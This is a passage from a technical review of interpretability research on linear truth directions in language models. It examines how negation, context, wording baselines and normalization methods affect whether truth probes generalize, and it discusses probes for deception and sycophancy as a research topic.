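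| Direction | Average change in diff | Change where the model was most confident of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific (average) | +0.05 | About +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | About −0.11 |

These effects are small. A change of +0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%, and −0.07 lowers it by about 7%. Steering had little effect where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, so it mostly adjusted the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes. The helpful specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

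Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, with only the specific ones influencing the output. A general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. A simpler possible explanation for their steering result is that the general direction matches the test questions less well. All the test questions are factual, and many of the specific directions come from datasets of facts, while the general direction also reflects sycophantic lying. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which suggests that the match between direction and test matters at least as much as generality. Repeating the experiment on questions where a user pushes a wrong answer would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

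## Whether the polarity-dependent dimension persists through the layers

Bürger and colleagues measured t_G and t_P at only one layer of each model. Their results therefore can't show whether t_P, the part of the true-false difference that reverses under negation, is a lasting part of how a model represents truth or an intermediate step in working out whether a statement is true. Answering that requires measuring both directions across layers.

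### The balance shifts with depth

Poulis and colleagues examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fitting a logistic regression probe at each of its 32 layers on affirmative statements about cities, then testing it on negated ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked them almost completely in reverse, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly.

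They also calculated how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains.

| Layer | Share explained by t_G | Share explained by t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than t_P's | falling |

These shares fit the inversions well. If the two directions are perpendicular and the shares are proportional to their squared lengths, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, much like association and truth in the Paris and Japan example. The affirmative and negated truth directions then have a cosine of about −0.58. An affirmative probe should invert as long as t_P is longer than t_G, which is until about layer 12.

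Layer 12 is also where Bürger and colleagues measured LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of this model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

Sentence polarity alone can't produce the early probes' AUROC near 0 on negated statements, although the probes are described as capturing polarity. All the test statements are negated, so a score that tracked only the presence of "not" would be the same for each and give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that tracks truth in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones.

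A falling share also doesn't prove that t_P goes away. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If t_P kept a length of 2 while t_G grew from 1 to 4, t_P's share of their combined squared length would fall from 80% to 20%. Later layers do sometimes cancel what earlier ones wrote. Across 14 models, Vicidomini found that the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, began to write against the truth direction just after the layer where that direction worked best. But he derived the direction from affirmative statements alone, so it mixes t_G with t_P, and the result doesn't show which of them the model was cancelling.

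### Other models

Poulis and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In all three, probes transferred well among affirmative, negated and joined statements about cities, so each model forms a direction that works for both polarities. However, Poulis and colleagues calculated the shares of t_G and t_P only for Llama-3.1-8B, so they showed the crossover at layer 12 only in that model.

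LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, shows a similar sequence. Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations for city statements and their negations at several layers. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. These are visual impressions from two-dimensional plots, but they match what the equation predicts as t_G overtakes t_P.

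In Qwen2.5-1.5B the change comes later, if at all. Vicidomini's affirmative direction was still almost completely inverted on negated statements at layer 14 of 28. At layer 15, the direction along which differences between true and false statements varied most had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and 0.16 with t_G. Llama-3.1-8B had passed its crossover by the same relative depth. Truth was most readable in the Qwen model at layer 16, so choosing the layer with the clearest truth signal doesn't guarantee that t_P has faded.

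In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer weaker evidence from Gemma-2-9B. They fitted probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on joined statements and facts from other topics. TTPD, the classifier that adjusts its threshold for polarity, gave steady results from about layer 21 of 42, while logistic regression fluctuated more. Polarity may therefore still affect the readout halfway through this model, but the difference could also come from how the two methods fit their directions.

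### Association first, negation later

Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent the "close association" from the Paris and Japan example first. Early layers would represent only that Paris and France belong together, and later layers would combine this with the "not" to compute whether the statement is true.

Studies of negation broadly fit this order. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou et al., 2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then moves a combined representation, such as "not an amphibian", to the position where the model will answer. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces sensitivity to negation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, mainly to layers 4 to 6.

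Zhou and colleagues also found attention heads in late layers that promote the affirmative answer even when the prompt contains "not". Switching off late attention made the models much more accurate on negative prompts, so some processing that ignores negation continues after the model has built the negated representation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that heads that support the original answer attend less to the answer's tokens when the prompt is negated. Negation may therefore weaken the association itself as well as reverse its meaning afterwards. All these experiments test how a model completes a sentence, so they are only indirect evidence of how it represents the truth of a finished one.

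### An exclusive-or of truth and negation

The sign of t_P is also the exclusive-or of truth and negation, so the model might compute truth first and derive t_P from it. Let *a* be +1 when the two names belong together and −1 when they don't, with τ for truth and *p* for polarity as before. Then

a = τp and τ = ap

Each quantity is the product of the other two, so the model could start with association and compute truth as an exclusive-or, or start with truth and compute association the same way. The labels can't distinguish these cases, but the order in which the directions appear might, since a model can't derive a quantity before it has the inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, t_P is strong while t_G is still weak, which suggests that the model starts with association. This isn't conclusive, because a share of 0.10 at layer 7 could still reflect a weak truth signal that the model already uses.

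In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in a logic task. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The task was to determine whether the claim must be true, must be false or could be either. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on the product of their polarities, so the claim is true if both are affirmative or both are negated, and false otherwise.

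Doan and colleagues tested which quantities the models use. For each quantity, they learned a 64-dimensional subspace, replaced the component of one prompt's activation in that subspace with the component from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3-8B on the hardest of several checks, with each rate taken at the best layer.

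| Quantity exchanged | At the end of the claim | Where the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of the two polarities | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The separate polarities are easiest to isolate near the end of the claim, while their product still controls the answer later. The subspace for the product, learned only from sentences with "did not", also worked for "never" and even for "failed to", which contains no negative word. If factual statements follow the same pattern, association and polarity would fade as separate quantities once the model had combined them into truth. But in this task the product matches the answer the model is about to give, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart.

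### Exclusive-ors that nobody needs

A third possibility is that t_P has no function. In a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks set out to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that models which represent two features will often also represent their exclusive-or (XOR). Marks took city statements in affirmative and negated form and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The model had no obvious use for this fact, and Marks concluded that Shah was right.

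High accuracy matters here because a probe can get three of the four combinations right, and so score 75%, without any exclusive-or. One commenter who tried a similar test on product reviews reached only 75%.

Exclusive-ors of this kind could cause the failures on negation, just as a hidden component tied to English could make t_G unreliable on French text. Marks pointed out that if truth and its exclusive-ors with other features were equally strong, a probe would fall to chance whenever a feature that was constant in its training data changed, but that probes usually do better. His partial explanation was that exclusive-ors are weaker. When the directions in his data were ranked by variation, the presence of "not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards.

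His own experiment suggests that negation is a special case. A truth probe fitted on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one fitted on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. If t_P were merely incidental, the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice" should hurt transfer by a similar amount. Instead, the component tied to negation is large enough to reverse a probe, which suggests that the model uses it. One reply to the post made the related point that a model may need to combine features with "not" to handle negation.

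Marks and the commenters disagreed about where the useless exclusive-ors come from. Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and took the result as evidence against pure chance. A commenter responded by showing that exclusive-ors did appear in small random networks. Another proposed that two features interfere with each other when the same attention heads help to write both, so each looks slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can pick up that difference.

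### What wording alone can predict

Some inversions may have nothing to do with truth or association. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. He calls their score a floor, because a probe has to beat it to show that the activations add anything. The table compares these floors with the published accuracies of the difference-of-means probes.

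| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In the first row, a classifier that uses only the statements' wording, with no information about numerical size, gets every statement wrong, because a first number that indicates a true "larger than" statement indicates a false "smaller than" one. The wording is therefore enough to explain the 13B probe's score of 0.07. Marks and Tegmark had presented the opposite directions for these two datasets in the 13B model, and their alignment in the 70B model, as a sign that larger models form more abstract concepts. The 70B probe does use information beyond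 the wording, since it scores far above the wording-only classifier, but its score of 0.55 is still close to chance.

The city statements are a better test, because wording predicts their truth no better than chance (0.46 on new statements). The floor is 0.35 because the negated set repeats every city-country pair with the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorized some pairs gets those wrong. The 70B probe's 0.37 is so close to this floor that it could reflect either t_P or memorized pairs.

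This objection doesn't apply to the inversion in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probe was almost perfect on affirmative statements it had not seen, so it could not have been relying on wording or memorized pairs. Vicidomini tested on facts he had left out of the fit, so memorized pairs can't explain his AUROC of 0.079 either. The bottom two rows of the table are further evidence for a general component, since the probes transfer almost perfectly where they can't rely on wording.

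### Larger models and interventions on t_P

The evidence so far suggests that the polarity-dependent dimension is a stage rather than a permanent feature in Llama-3.1-8B, but there is little evidence for other models. Poulis and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. The 70B result on negated cities comes from one layer, and a sufficiently early layer could show an inversion even if the model separates truth from association in later layers. The obvious next step is to measure t_G and t_P at every layer of several larger models, using negations of facts that the probe was not trained on. Reporting their lengths relative to the noise along each direction, as well as their shares, would show whether t_P shrinks or t_G merely outgrows it.

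Measurement alone can't show how t_P affects the model's output, and existing steering experiments provide only weak evidence. The direction that Marks and Tegmark found from affirmative city statements is 2(t_G + t_P), while the one from cities and their negations is close to 2t_G, so they differ mainly in t_P. When they steered affirmative Spanish statements, the second direction had the larger effect in both models, whether they were making the model treat false statements as true or true ones as false. This suggests that t_P doesn't determine the model's judgment at the layers they changed, but the two directions also come from different data, which could explain the result.

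A cleaner experiment would change only the component along t_P. After making t_P perpendicular to t_G, it would replace this component of "Paris is in Japan" at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B with the one from "Paris is in France". If the model computes truth from association, later layers should then represent the statement as true. The same replacement in "Paris is not in Japan" should make them represent that statement as false. If t_P is incidental, or if the model derives it from truth for some other purpose, the replacement should not change how later layers represent the truth of either statement. Repeating it at layer 20 would test whether the model still uses t_P once t_G dominates.

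## Whether a component common to all contexts can be isolated

A direction that separates true from false statements in several contexts could be one feature that the model uses in all of them, or a sum of unrelated features that each work in only one. This applies to probes fitted on pooled data and to t_G, the part of the true-false difference that keeps its sign under negation.

### One probe, two unrelated features

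Suppose that a model records truth in a different number for each kind of text.

| Context | True statements | False statements | Scores, probe from A | Scores, probe from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The difference of means for A and B together is (1, 1, 0). A probe using this direction is perfect in both contexts, even though the concept's directions in A and B share no component, and it does no better than guessing in C.

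A single probe can also work in far more than two contexts, even when their directions differ. Let δᵢ be the mean activation of the true statements in context *i* minus the mean of the false ones. A probe w scores true statements higher than false ones on average in that context if w·δᵢ is positive. If no δᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, some w satisfies w·δᵢ = 1 for every context at once, and activations with 4,096 numbers allow up to 4,096 such contexts. The directions can even be nearly opposite. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) have a cosine of −0.98, but the probe (0, 10) gives a gap of 1 on both. Noise limits this in practice, since the probe also multiplies any noise in the second number by ten. Success on pooled data therefore shows that the signals are strong enough to combine, but not that they are the same.

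t_G has this problem too. It is half the sum of the affirmative and negated truth directions, and t_P is half their difference, so any two vectors at all can be written in this way. If affirmative and negated statements used two unrelated directions, perpendicular and equally long, t_G and t_P would also come out equally long. Poulis and colleagues found roughly equal shares at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that layer, the two polarities alone can't tell us whether the model has a general direction plus one that reverses, or simply one direction for each polarity. Later layers are more informative, because t_G is longer there and the affirmative and negated directions must overlap.

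### Testing on a context left out of training

A stronger test is to fit the probe on all contexts but one, evaluate it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each context. In the example above, the probe fitted on A and B would have an AUROC of 0.5 on C.

A larger example shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. It has seven contexts, and in context i the average true activation is g + sᵢ and the average false one is −(g + sᵢ), where g is the general component and sᵢ is specific to that context and has length 3. The vectors g and s₁ to s₇ are all perpendicular to each other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The formula relating AUROC to the gap between average scores gives these values for difference-of-means probes.

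| Training and test | AUROC if g has length 1 | AUROC if there is no g |
|---|---|---|
| One context, tested on the same context | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All seven contexts, tested on the same seven | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Six contexts, tested on the seventh | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| One context, tested on another | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Pooled training gives almost the same result whether or not a general component exists, but leaving a context out of training clearly separates the two cases. Azizian and colleagues found that a pooled probe nearly matched separate ones, but that probes did much worse on held-out tasks. These findings are therefore compatible, and they don't rule out a general component, since the middle column has the same pattern.

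In the middle column, transfer should also improve with more training contexts, reaching 0.90 with 40 and approaching a ceiling of 0.92. In the other column, it would stay at 0.50 however many contexts one added. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added training tasks. This is therefore better evidence for a shared component than the success of any pooled probe.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with five question-answering datasets and 11 models. Probes trained on one dataset to detect whether a supplied answer is correct had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on another. Training on several datasets and testing on the one left out raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. However, these averages exclude HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, on which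 the probes scored below chance. The results support a component shared by several of the datasets, but not one shared by all five.

Testing a probe on a context left out of its training can also reveal that it relies on a proxy. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies probes that estimate how well a language learner writes. Exam prompts at each level call for particular topics, so a probe fitted and tested on the same nine collections of learner writing can rely on topic instead of skill. A probe can still learn to do this when a whole collection is held out of training, but it will then score lower on that collection.

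However, this test can succeed even when no component is common to all contexts. Suppose the model represents truth in the first number in contexts A and C, and in the second number in B and D. Whichever context is left out, the other one in its pair remains in the training data, so all four tests succeed. This could happen in practice, since Ying and colleagues found evidence of directions shared by only some domains. One solution is to use transfer between single contexts to find the groups, and then leave out a whole group at a time.

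Another weak form of evidence is a high cosine between the direction fitted on all the data and the one fitted with a source left out. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.731 to 0.900 for a direction that separates two ways of framing moral questions, and concludes that it is geometrically stable. But with four sources, the two directions share most of their training data. If each source had its own perpendicular direction of equal length, the sum of three would still have a cosine of

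3 / (√3 × √4) ≈ 0.87

with the sum of all four. The measured cosines are therefore no evidence of a common direction. The accuracies are better evidence, since three of the four left-out sources scored at least 0.90.

Those accuracies may still depend on wording that the sources share. On questions rewritten to avoid the original templates, the activation probe in *Rule vs. Consequence* scored 0.594, while a simple keyword detector scored 0.750. Fitting a wording-only classifier like Garg's on the same training contexts and testing it unchanged on the one left out would show how much of the transfer is possible from wording alone.

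### Averaging over balanced contexts

The simplest way to estimate a general component is to take the difference of means in each context and average the results with equal weights. A component that reverses between two contexts, as t_P does, cancels exactly. Components that are unrelated across contexts shrink but don't cancel. If the context-specific components are as long as the general one, the average over seven contexts has a cosine of 0.94 with g. If they are three times as long, the cosine is 0.66, and reaching 0.94 takes 63 contexts.

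The method assumes that the context-specific components don't point in similar directions. Vicidomini's results give some reason to doubt this. He compared truth directions for many categories of fact in 14 models and found that the directions were arranged similarly in every pair of models, with a mean agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement noise. The differences between categories are evidently not just sampling error, and an average over a few related categories could keep much of what is specific to them. The average would also keep any component that is constant across the chosen contexts but reverses elsewhere, which was Kretschmar's objection about French text.

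A more basic problem is that averaging always produces a vector, whether or not all contexts share a component. For contexts A and B in the first example, the average is (1, 1, 0), and only a further context can show that this isn't a general component.

### Removing each context's mean

Contexts often differ by an overall shift, such as the one a shared instruction adds to every activation. Subtracting each context's mean removes this shift, so a single threshold can work across contexts. The subtraction needs no truth labels, but it needs a sample of activations from each context, so it can't help with one isolated statement.

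Subtracting each context's mean also assumes that every context has the same proportion of true statements. Suppose that true statements lie at 1 and false ones at −1. In a context where 80% are true, the mean is 0.6, and subtracting it moves true statements to 0.4 and false ones to −1.6. In a context where 20% are true, they move to 1.6 and −0.4. The distance between true statements in the first context and false ones in the second shrinks from 2 to 0.8. If a context contains only true statements, their average moves to 0, the same as the overall average.

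Even with balanced data, this method corrects only the shift between contexts. If truth is represented in the first coordinate of the activations in one context and in the second coordinate in another, the two directions will still differ after the correction.

### Normalizing within clusters

Contrast-consistent search, the method for finding truth without labels, includes a form of mean removal. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the proposed answer, such as the same film review followed by "positive" or "negative". It subtracts the mean activation of all the "positive" versions from each "positive" activation, does the same for the "negative" versions, and rescales both. This removes the effect of the final word, but *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can leave a different distracting feature in place.

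They put one random word at the end of half the prompt pairs and another at the end of the rest. Both prompts in a pair have the same random word, so its effect should cancel when one subtracts one activation from the other. It doesn't cancel if the model also represents the exclusive-or of the random word and the proposed answer. In simplified form, the difference within a pair is then

d + τk + cx

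Here d is the effect of "positive" versus "negative", k is the direction that encodes which answer is right, and x is the exclusive-or. The number τ is +1 if "positive" is right and −1 otherwise, while c is +1 for one random word and −1 for the other. In balanced data the overall mean is d, and subtracting it leaves τk + cx. If x is longer than k, a method without labels will sort the reviews by random word.

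Laurito and colleagues remove x as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Group the pairs by applying a clustering algorithm to these averages.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and rescale, treating "positive" and "negative" versions separately.
4. Search for the truth direction in the normalized differences.

Within a cluster where every pair has the same random word, the mean difference is d + cx, so subtracting it leaves only τk. The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about which answer is right. Otherwise the clusters could separate right from wrong, and normalization would remove the signal. Laurito and colleagues say that this assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

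The table gives average accuracies for Mistral-7B. In the second test, the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice. The top-component method uses the direction along which the differences vary most.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
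| Random words | Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The gains are large in three of the four cases. But the normalization does not remove any exclusive-or of the right answer and the context, because its mean is zero within each cluster. After normalization the difference would be τ(k + cy), where y is that exclusive-or, and k and y have the same roles as t_G and t_P. Cluster normalization can therefore remove what a context adds to every activation, but not the context's effect on the truth direction.

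Clustering also made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues changed how the prompt framed a set of factual claims. With or without it, the top-component method scored 0.66 with a plain question and 0.79 with a request for careful, literal answers. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts, so a probe trained with labels could extract the information equally well from either.

### Aligning subspaces

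Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) looks for variables that several sets of activations have in common. Each set is a matrix Xᵢ with one row per item, and the items must be in the same order in every set. GCCA finds a table of shared scores G, and a separate projection Wᵢ for each set, that minimize

Σᵢ ‖G − XᵢWᵢ‖²

subject to the columns of G being perpendicular and of length 1. If the sets were the same facts in different contexts, the columns of G would be properties of those facts that one can recover in every context.

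GCCA gives each context its own projection, so it finds a shared variable rather than a shared direction. In the example at the start of this section, it would use the first number for A and the second for B, and would find a perfect correlation between them. This would correctly show that truth is present in both contexts, but it would not provide a single probe that works in both.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GCCA to align layers and then compared contexts. They gave Llama-3.1-70B descriptions of objects and asked for the word, such as "raisin" for a dried grape. Each context was a different set of worked examples placed before the question. The middle and late layers shared a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions, out of 8,192. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, the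 subspaces from different contexts overlapped more, and the similarities between concepts became more alike across contexts.

Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts in one context, rotated it, and added it to an activation in another context. They had learned the rotation from other concepts in the two contexts. The edit moved the model's answer towards the new concept almost as much as an edit taken from the same context did, and far more than an edit in a random subspace. But a rotation can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), so this test could succeed even if the two contexts use perpendicular directions. The result supports the claim that relations between concepts persist across contexts, which is weaker than the claim that their directions do. They leave extracting a subspace shared across contexts to future work.

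*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a simplified setting in which each task is a linear regression and the weight vectors of all tasks lie in one subspace. Data labelled by task can identify the subspace only if the tasks' vectors span it, and even then the data cannot determine a particular set of axes within it. Similarly, affirmative and negated statements can identify the plane that contains the truth directions t_A and t_N, but treating t_G as a special axis of that plane requires a further assumption, such as giving the two polarities equal weight.

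### A few persona coordinates

Another approach is to choose a small set of directions in advance, using data unrelated to the contexts in question. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, did this for deception and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B:

1. Ask the model to answer the same questions as several characters. For deception they used eight deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and the default assistant.
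2. Average the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, and subtract the mean of these vectors.
3. Find the three directions along which the characters vary most.
4. Reduce every activation in a labelled dataset to its scores on these directions, and fit a logistic regression probe on the three scores.

This assumes that dishonest behaviour varies along the same directions as dishonest characters do, and that the quirks of each dataset mostly lie along other directions. Mahadik and Skapars tested it on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The three-score probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of different datasets. The gains were largest where transfer had been poor, but performance sometimes fell when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. Results were broadly similar on a larger model,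 Llama-3-8B.

Better transfer alone doesn't show that the persona directions are special, because probes that use only three scores have much less room to differ. Two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.58 in three dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the model's 3,072. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared their method with random subspaces and with the leading directions of the datasets, which are the right controls. But some of the test sets are very small, with as few as 22 examples, so chance may explain part of the pattern of large gains on weak pairs and losses on strong ones.

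The sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Leaving out one dataset at a time could miss this split, as in the example with four contexts. The persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups, but Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the groups are distinct states of the model or a result of how they built the axes.

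### When the strongest direction is the wrong one

It is tempting to look for a general component by collecting true-false differences from many contexts and taking the direction along which they are largest. This is the first principal direction v, which maximizes the sum of the squared dot products v·δ. The answer depends only on the sum of the outer products δδᵀ. Leaving out a constant factor, the differences for affirmative and negated statements are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, so the sum is

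(t_G + t_P)(t_G + t_P)ᵀ + (t_G − t_P)(t_G − t_P)ᵀ = 2(t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ)

The terms that contain both vectors cancel. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the first principal direction lies along the longer one. If they are also equally long, every direction in their plane fits equally well, and noise determines the result.

Vicidomini used this method to find the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B from pairs of true and false statements of both polarities. He didn't need polarity labels, or to know which statement in each pair was true, because δ and −δ have the same outer product. At layer 15, the result was almost the same direction as t_P and nearly perpendicular to t_G, as the equation predicts, since t_P is the longer vector in the middle of this model. The method is useful for discovering t_P, but a probe that used the method's strongest direction as a general truth direction would invert on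 one polarity.

Averaging avoids this problem because it keeps the signs, so t_P cancels instead of adding up. But it requires knowing which statement in each pair is true.

Mixing sources may cause a similar problem. On statements from CounterFact, a large set of facts, Vicidomini's principal direction had an AUROC of 0.792, against 0.854 for logistic regression. When he mixed in statements from TruthfulQA, the principal direction's AUROC fell to 0.638, while logistic regression's fell only to 0.841. He concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. But the two sources could still share a direction that his method missed, because the strongest direction in a mixture may be specific to one source.

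### A measure from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same question when they ask whether a group of neurons represents a variable in a way that generalizes to new situations. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed a measure called cross-condition generalization performance. To compute it, researchers train a linear decoder for a variable on some combinations of the other variables, test it on the remaining combinations, and average the decoder's performance over all the ways of splitting the combinations. Ordinary decoding, much like a pooled probe, tests the decoder on new trials of the same combinations it was trained on.

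They recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas while monkeys responded to images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the current rules from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization there was at chance. The way the neurons encoded the rules therefore differed between combinations of image and reward. Just before an image appeared, cross-condition generalization for the rules was lower in all three areas on trials where the monkey then made a mistake, while ordinary decoding didn't differ significantly.

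To apply the measure to truth, one would train on affirmative statements and test on negated ones, then do the reverse. Truth in Vicidomini's model is easy to decode at layer 14, but the AUROC of 0.079, which comes from one of these two tests, shows that it is far from abstract in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. Yet t_G works there for negated statements, so cross-condition generalization is a strict test. A high score shows that even a direction learned in one context works in the others, while a low score can mean either that the contexts share no component or that larger context-specific components hide the shared one. With more than two contexts, training on all but one and testing on the one left out is more likely to detect a shared component.

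Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used the measure on Llama and Qwen models in a text version of the monkeys' task. The models had to answer "left" or "right" to nonsense words, and the correct answers all reversed from time to time. In some sessions, after a single error, a model also switched its answers to the other words, and in those sessions its activations represented the current rules more abstractly. Training that directly encouraged this geometry in the higher layers made such sessions 2.7 times as common. The result suggests that the measure captures something models use, although the variable here is a rule rather than truth.

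### What would count as isolation

To show that they have isolated a general truth component, researchers need tests that a sum of unrelated directions would fail. The most basic test is to fix the direction and its sign using some contexts, then use it to separate true statements from false ones in a group of contexts unlike any of those. Its AUROC should be higher than that of a classifier that uses only the statements' wording, and should rise as researchers add training contexts.

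A further test is to estimate the direction from C, D and E and remove it from activations in A and B. If the direction is common to all contexts, transfer between A and B should fall to about chance. Probes fitted within A or B could still work, because they can use components specific to that context. The direction should not be estimated from A and B themselves, because removing it can then create a relationship between them. In the first example, A and B are unrelated, but removing (1, 1, 0) changes their average true activations from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). A probe from A would then be completely inverted in B. Ying and colleagues fitted the general directions they removed on the same domains they then examined, so their results don't settle this point.

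Neither test shows that the model uses the component. To show this, one would replace only this component of a false statement's activation with the same component from a true statement, and check whether the model's judgement changes in every context. Tang and colleagues ran the right controls for such an experiment, but their subspace represents which relation a prompt asks about, such as a country's capital, rather than whether a statement is true. In Llama-3-8B, after scrambling the examples in the prompt, they recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy by restoring 73 of 4,096 dimensions. Restoring the other 4,023 recovered none. When they used the subspace to switch the model to a different relation, they succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one from an unrelated task.

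None of the studies of truth directions discussed so far has applied all three tests to the same direction. A direction that passed all three would be common to the contexts tested, but it could still contain a component that reverses in a new context.

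## How premises and false demonstrations move truth readouts

Preceding text, unlike the contexts considered so far, can properly change whether a statement is true. "The children are wet" has no settled truth value until we know which children it refers to. If the text before it describes four children playing in water, a good probe's truth score should rise. The score should not change after a sentence about a street market or a string of random letters. A change in the score is an error only if the context does not justify it.

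Bao and colleagues distinguish truth based on what a model learned in training from truth based on a passage in the prompt. If a passage wrongly states that water boils at 50°C, the answer "50°C" is faithful to the passage but false about the world. A probe used to check summaries should score the answer against the passage, but a probe used to find factual errors should not.

### Premises and hypotheses

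Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to context when, and only when, they should. Their prompts pair a premise with a hypothesis. Some pairs come from SNLI, a dataset of sentences about pictures, which the model cannot see, and others from EntailmentBank, which supplies supporting facts for school science questions. In one prompt, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The proposed answer is either "December", which follows from the premises, or "June", which contradicts them.

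Each premise and hypothesis ends with "is correct" or "is incorrect", and the probes read the activation at that verdict. The probability of a hypothesis combines both versions:

p(H) = ½ (1 + p at "correct" − p at "incorrect")

Schouten and colleagues compared four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference of means, contrast-consistent search, and contrast-consistent reflection. The last is a new variant of contrast-consistent search that looks for a plane across which the two versions of each sentence are mirror images. The team fitted each probe once on prompts without premises and once on prompts with affirmed premises, in Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7b.

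The basic measurement is the premise effect, the probability of the hypothesis after an affirmed premise minus its probability without the premise. If "The children are wet" scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after the description of children in water, the premise effect is 0.3. The table gives a made-up example of each error score. All except SV are multiples of the premise effect.

| Score | What it penalizes | Example | Value |
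|---|---|---|---|
| SV | A premise effect in the wrong direction | The description lowers the probability to 0.4 instead | 0.1 |
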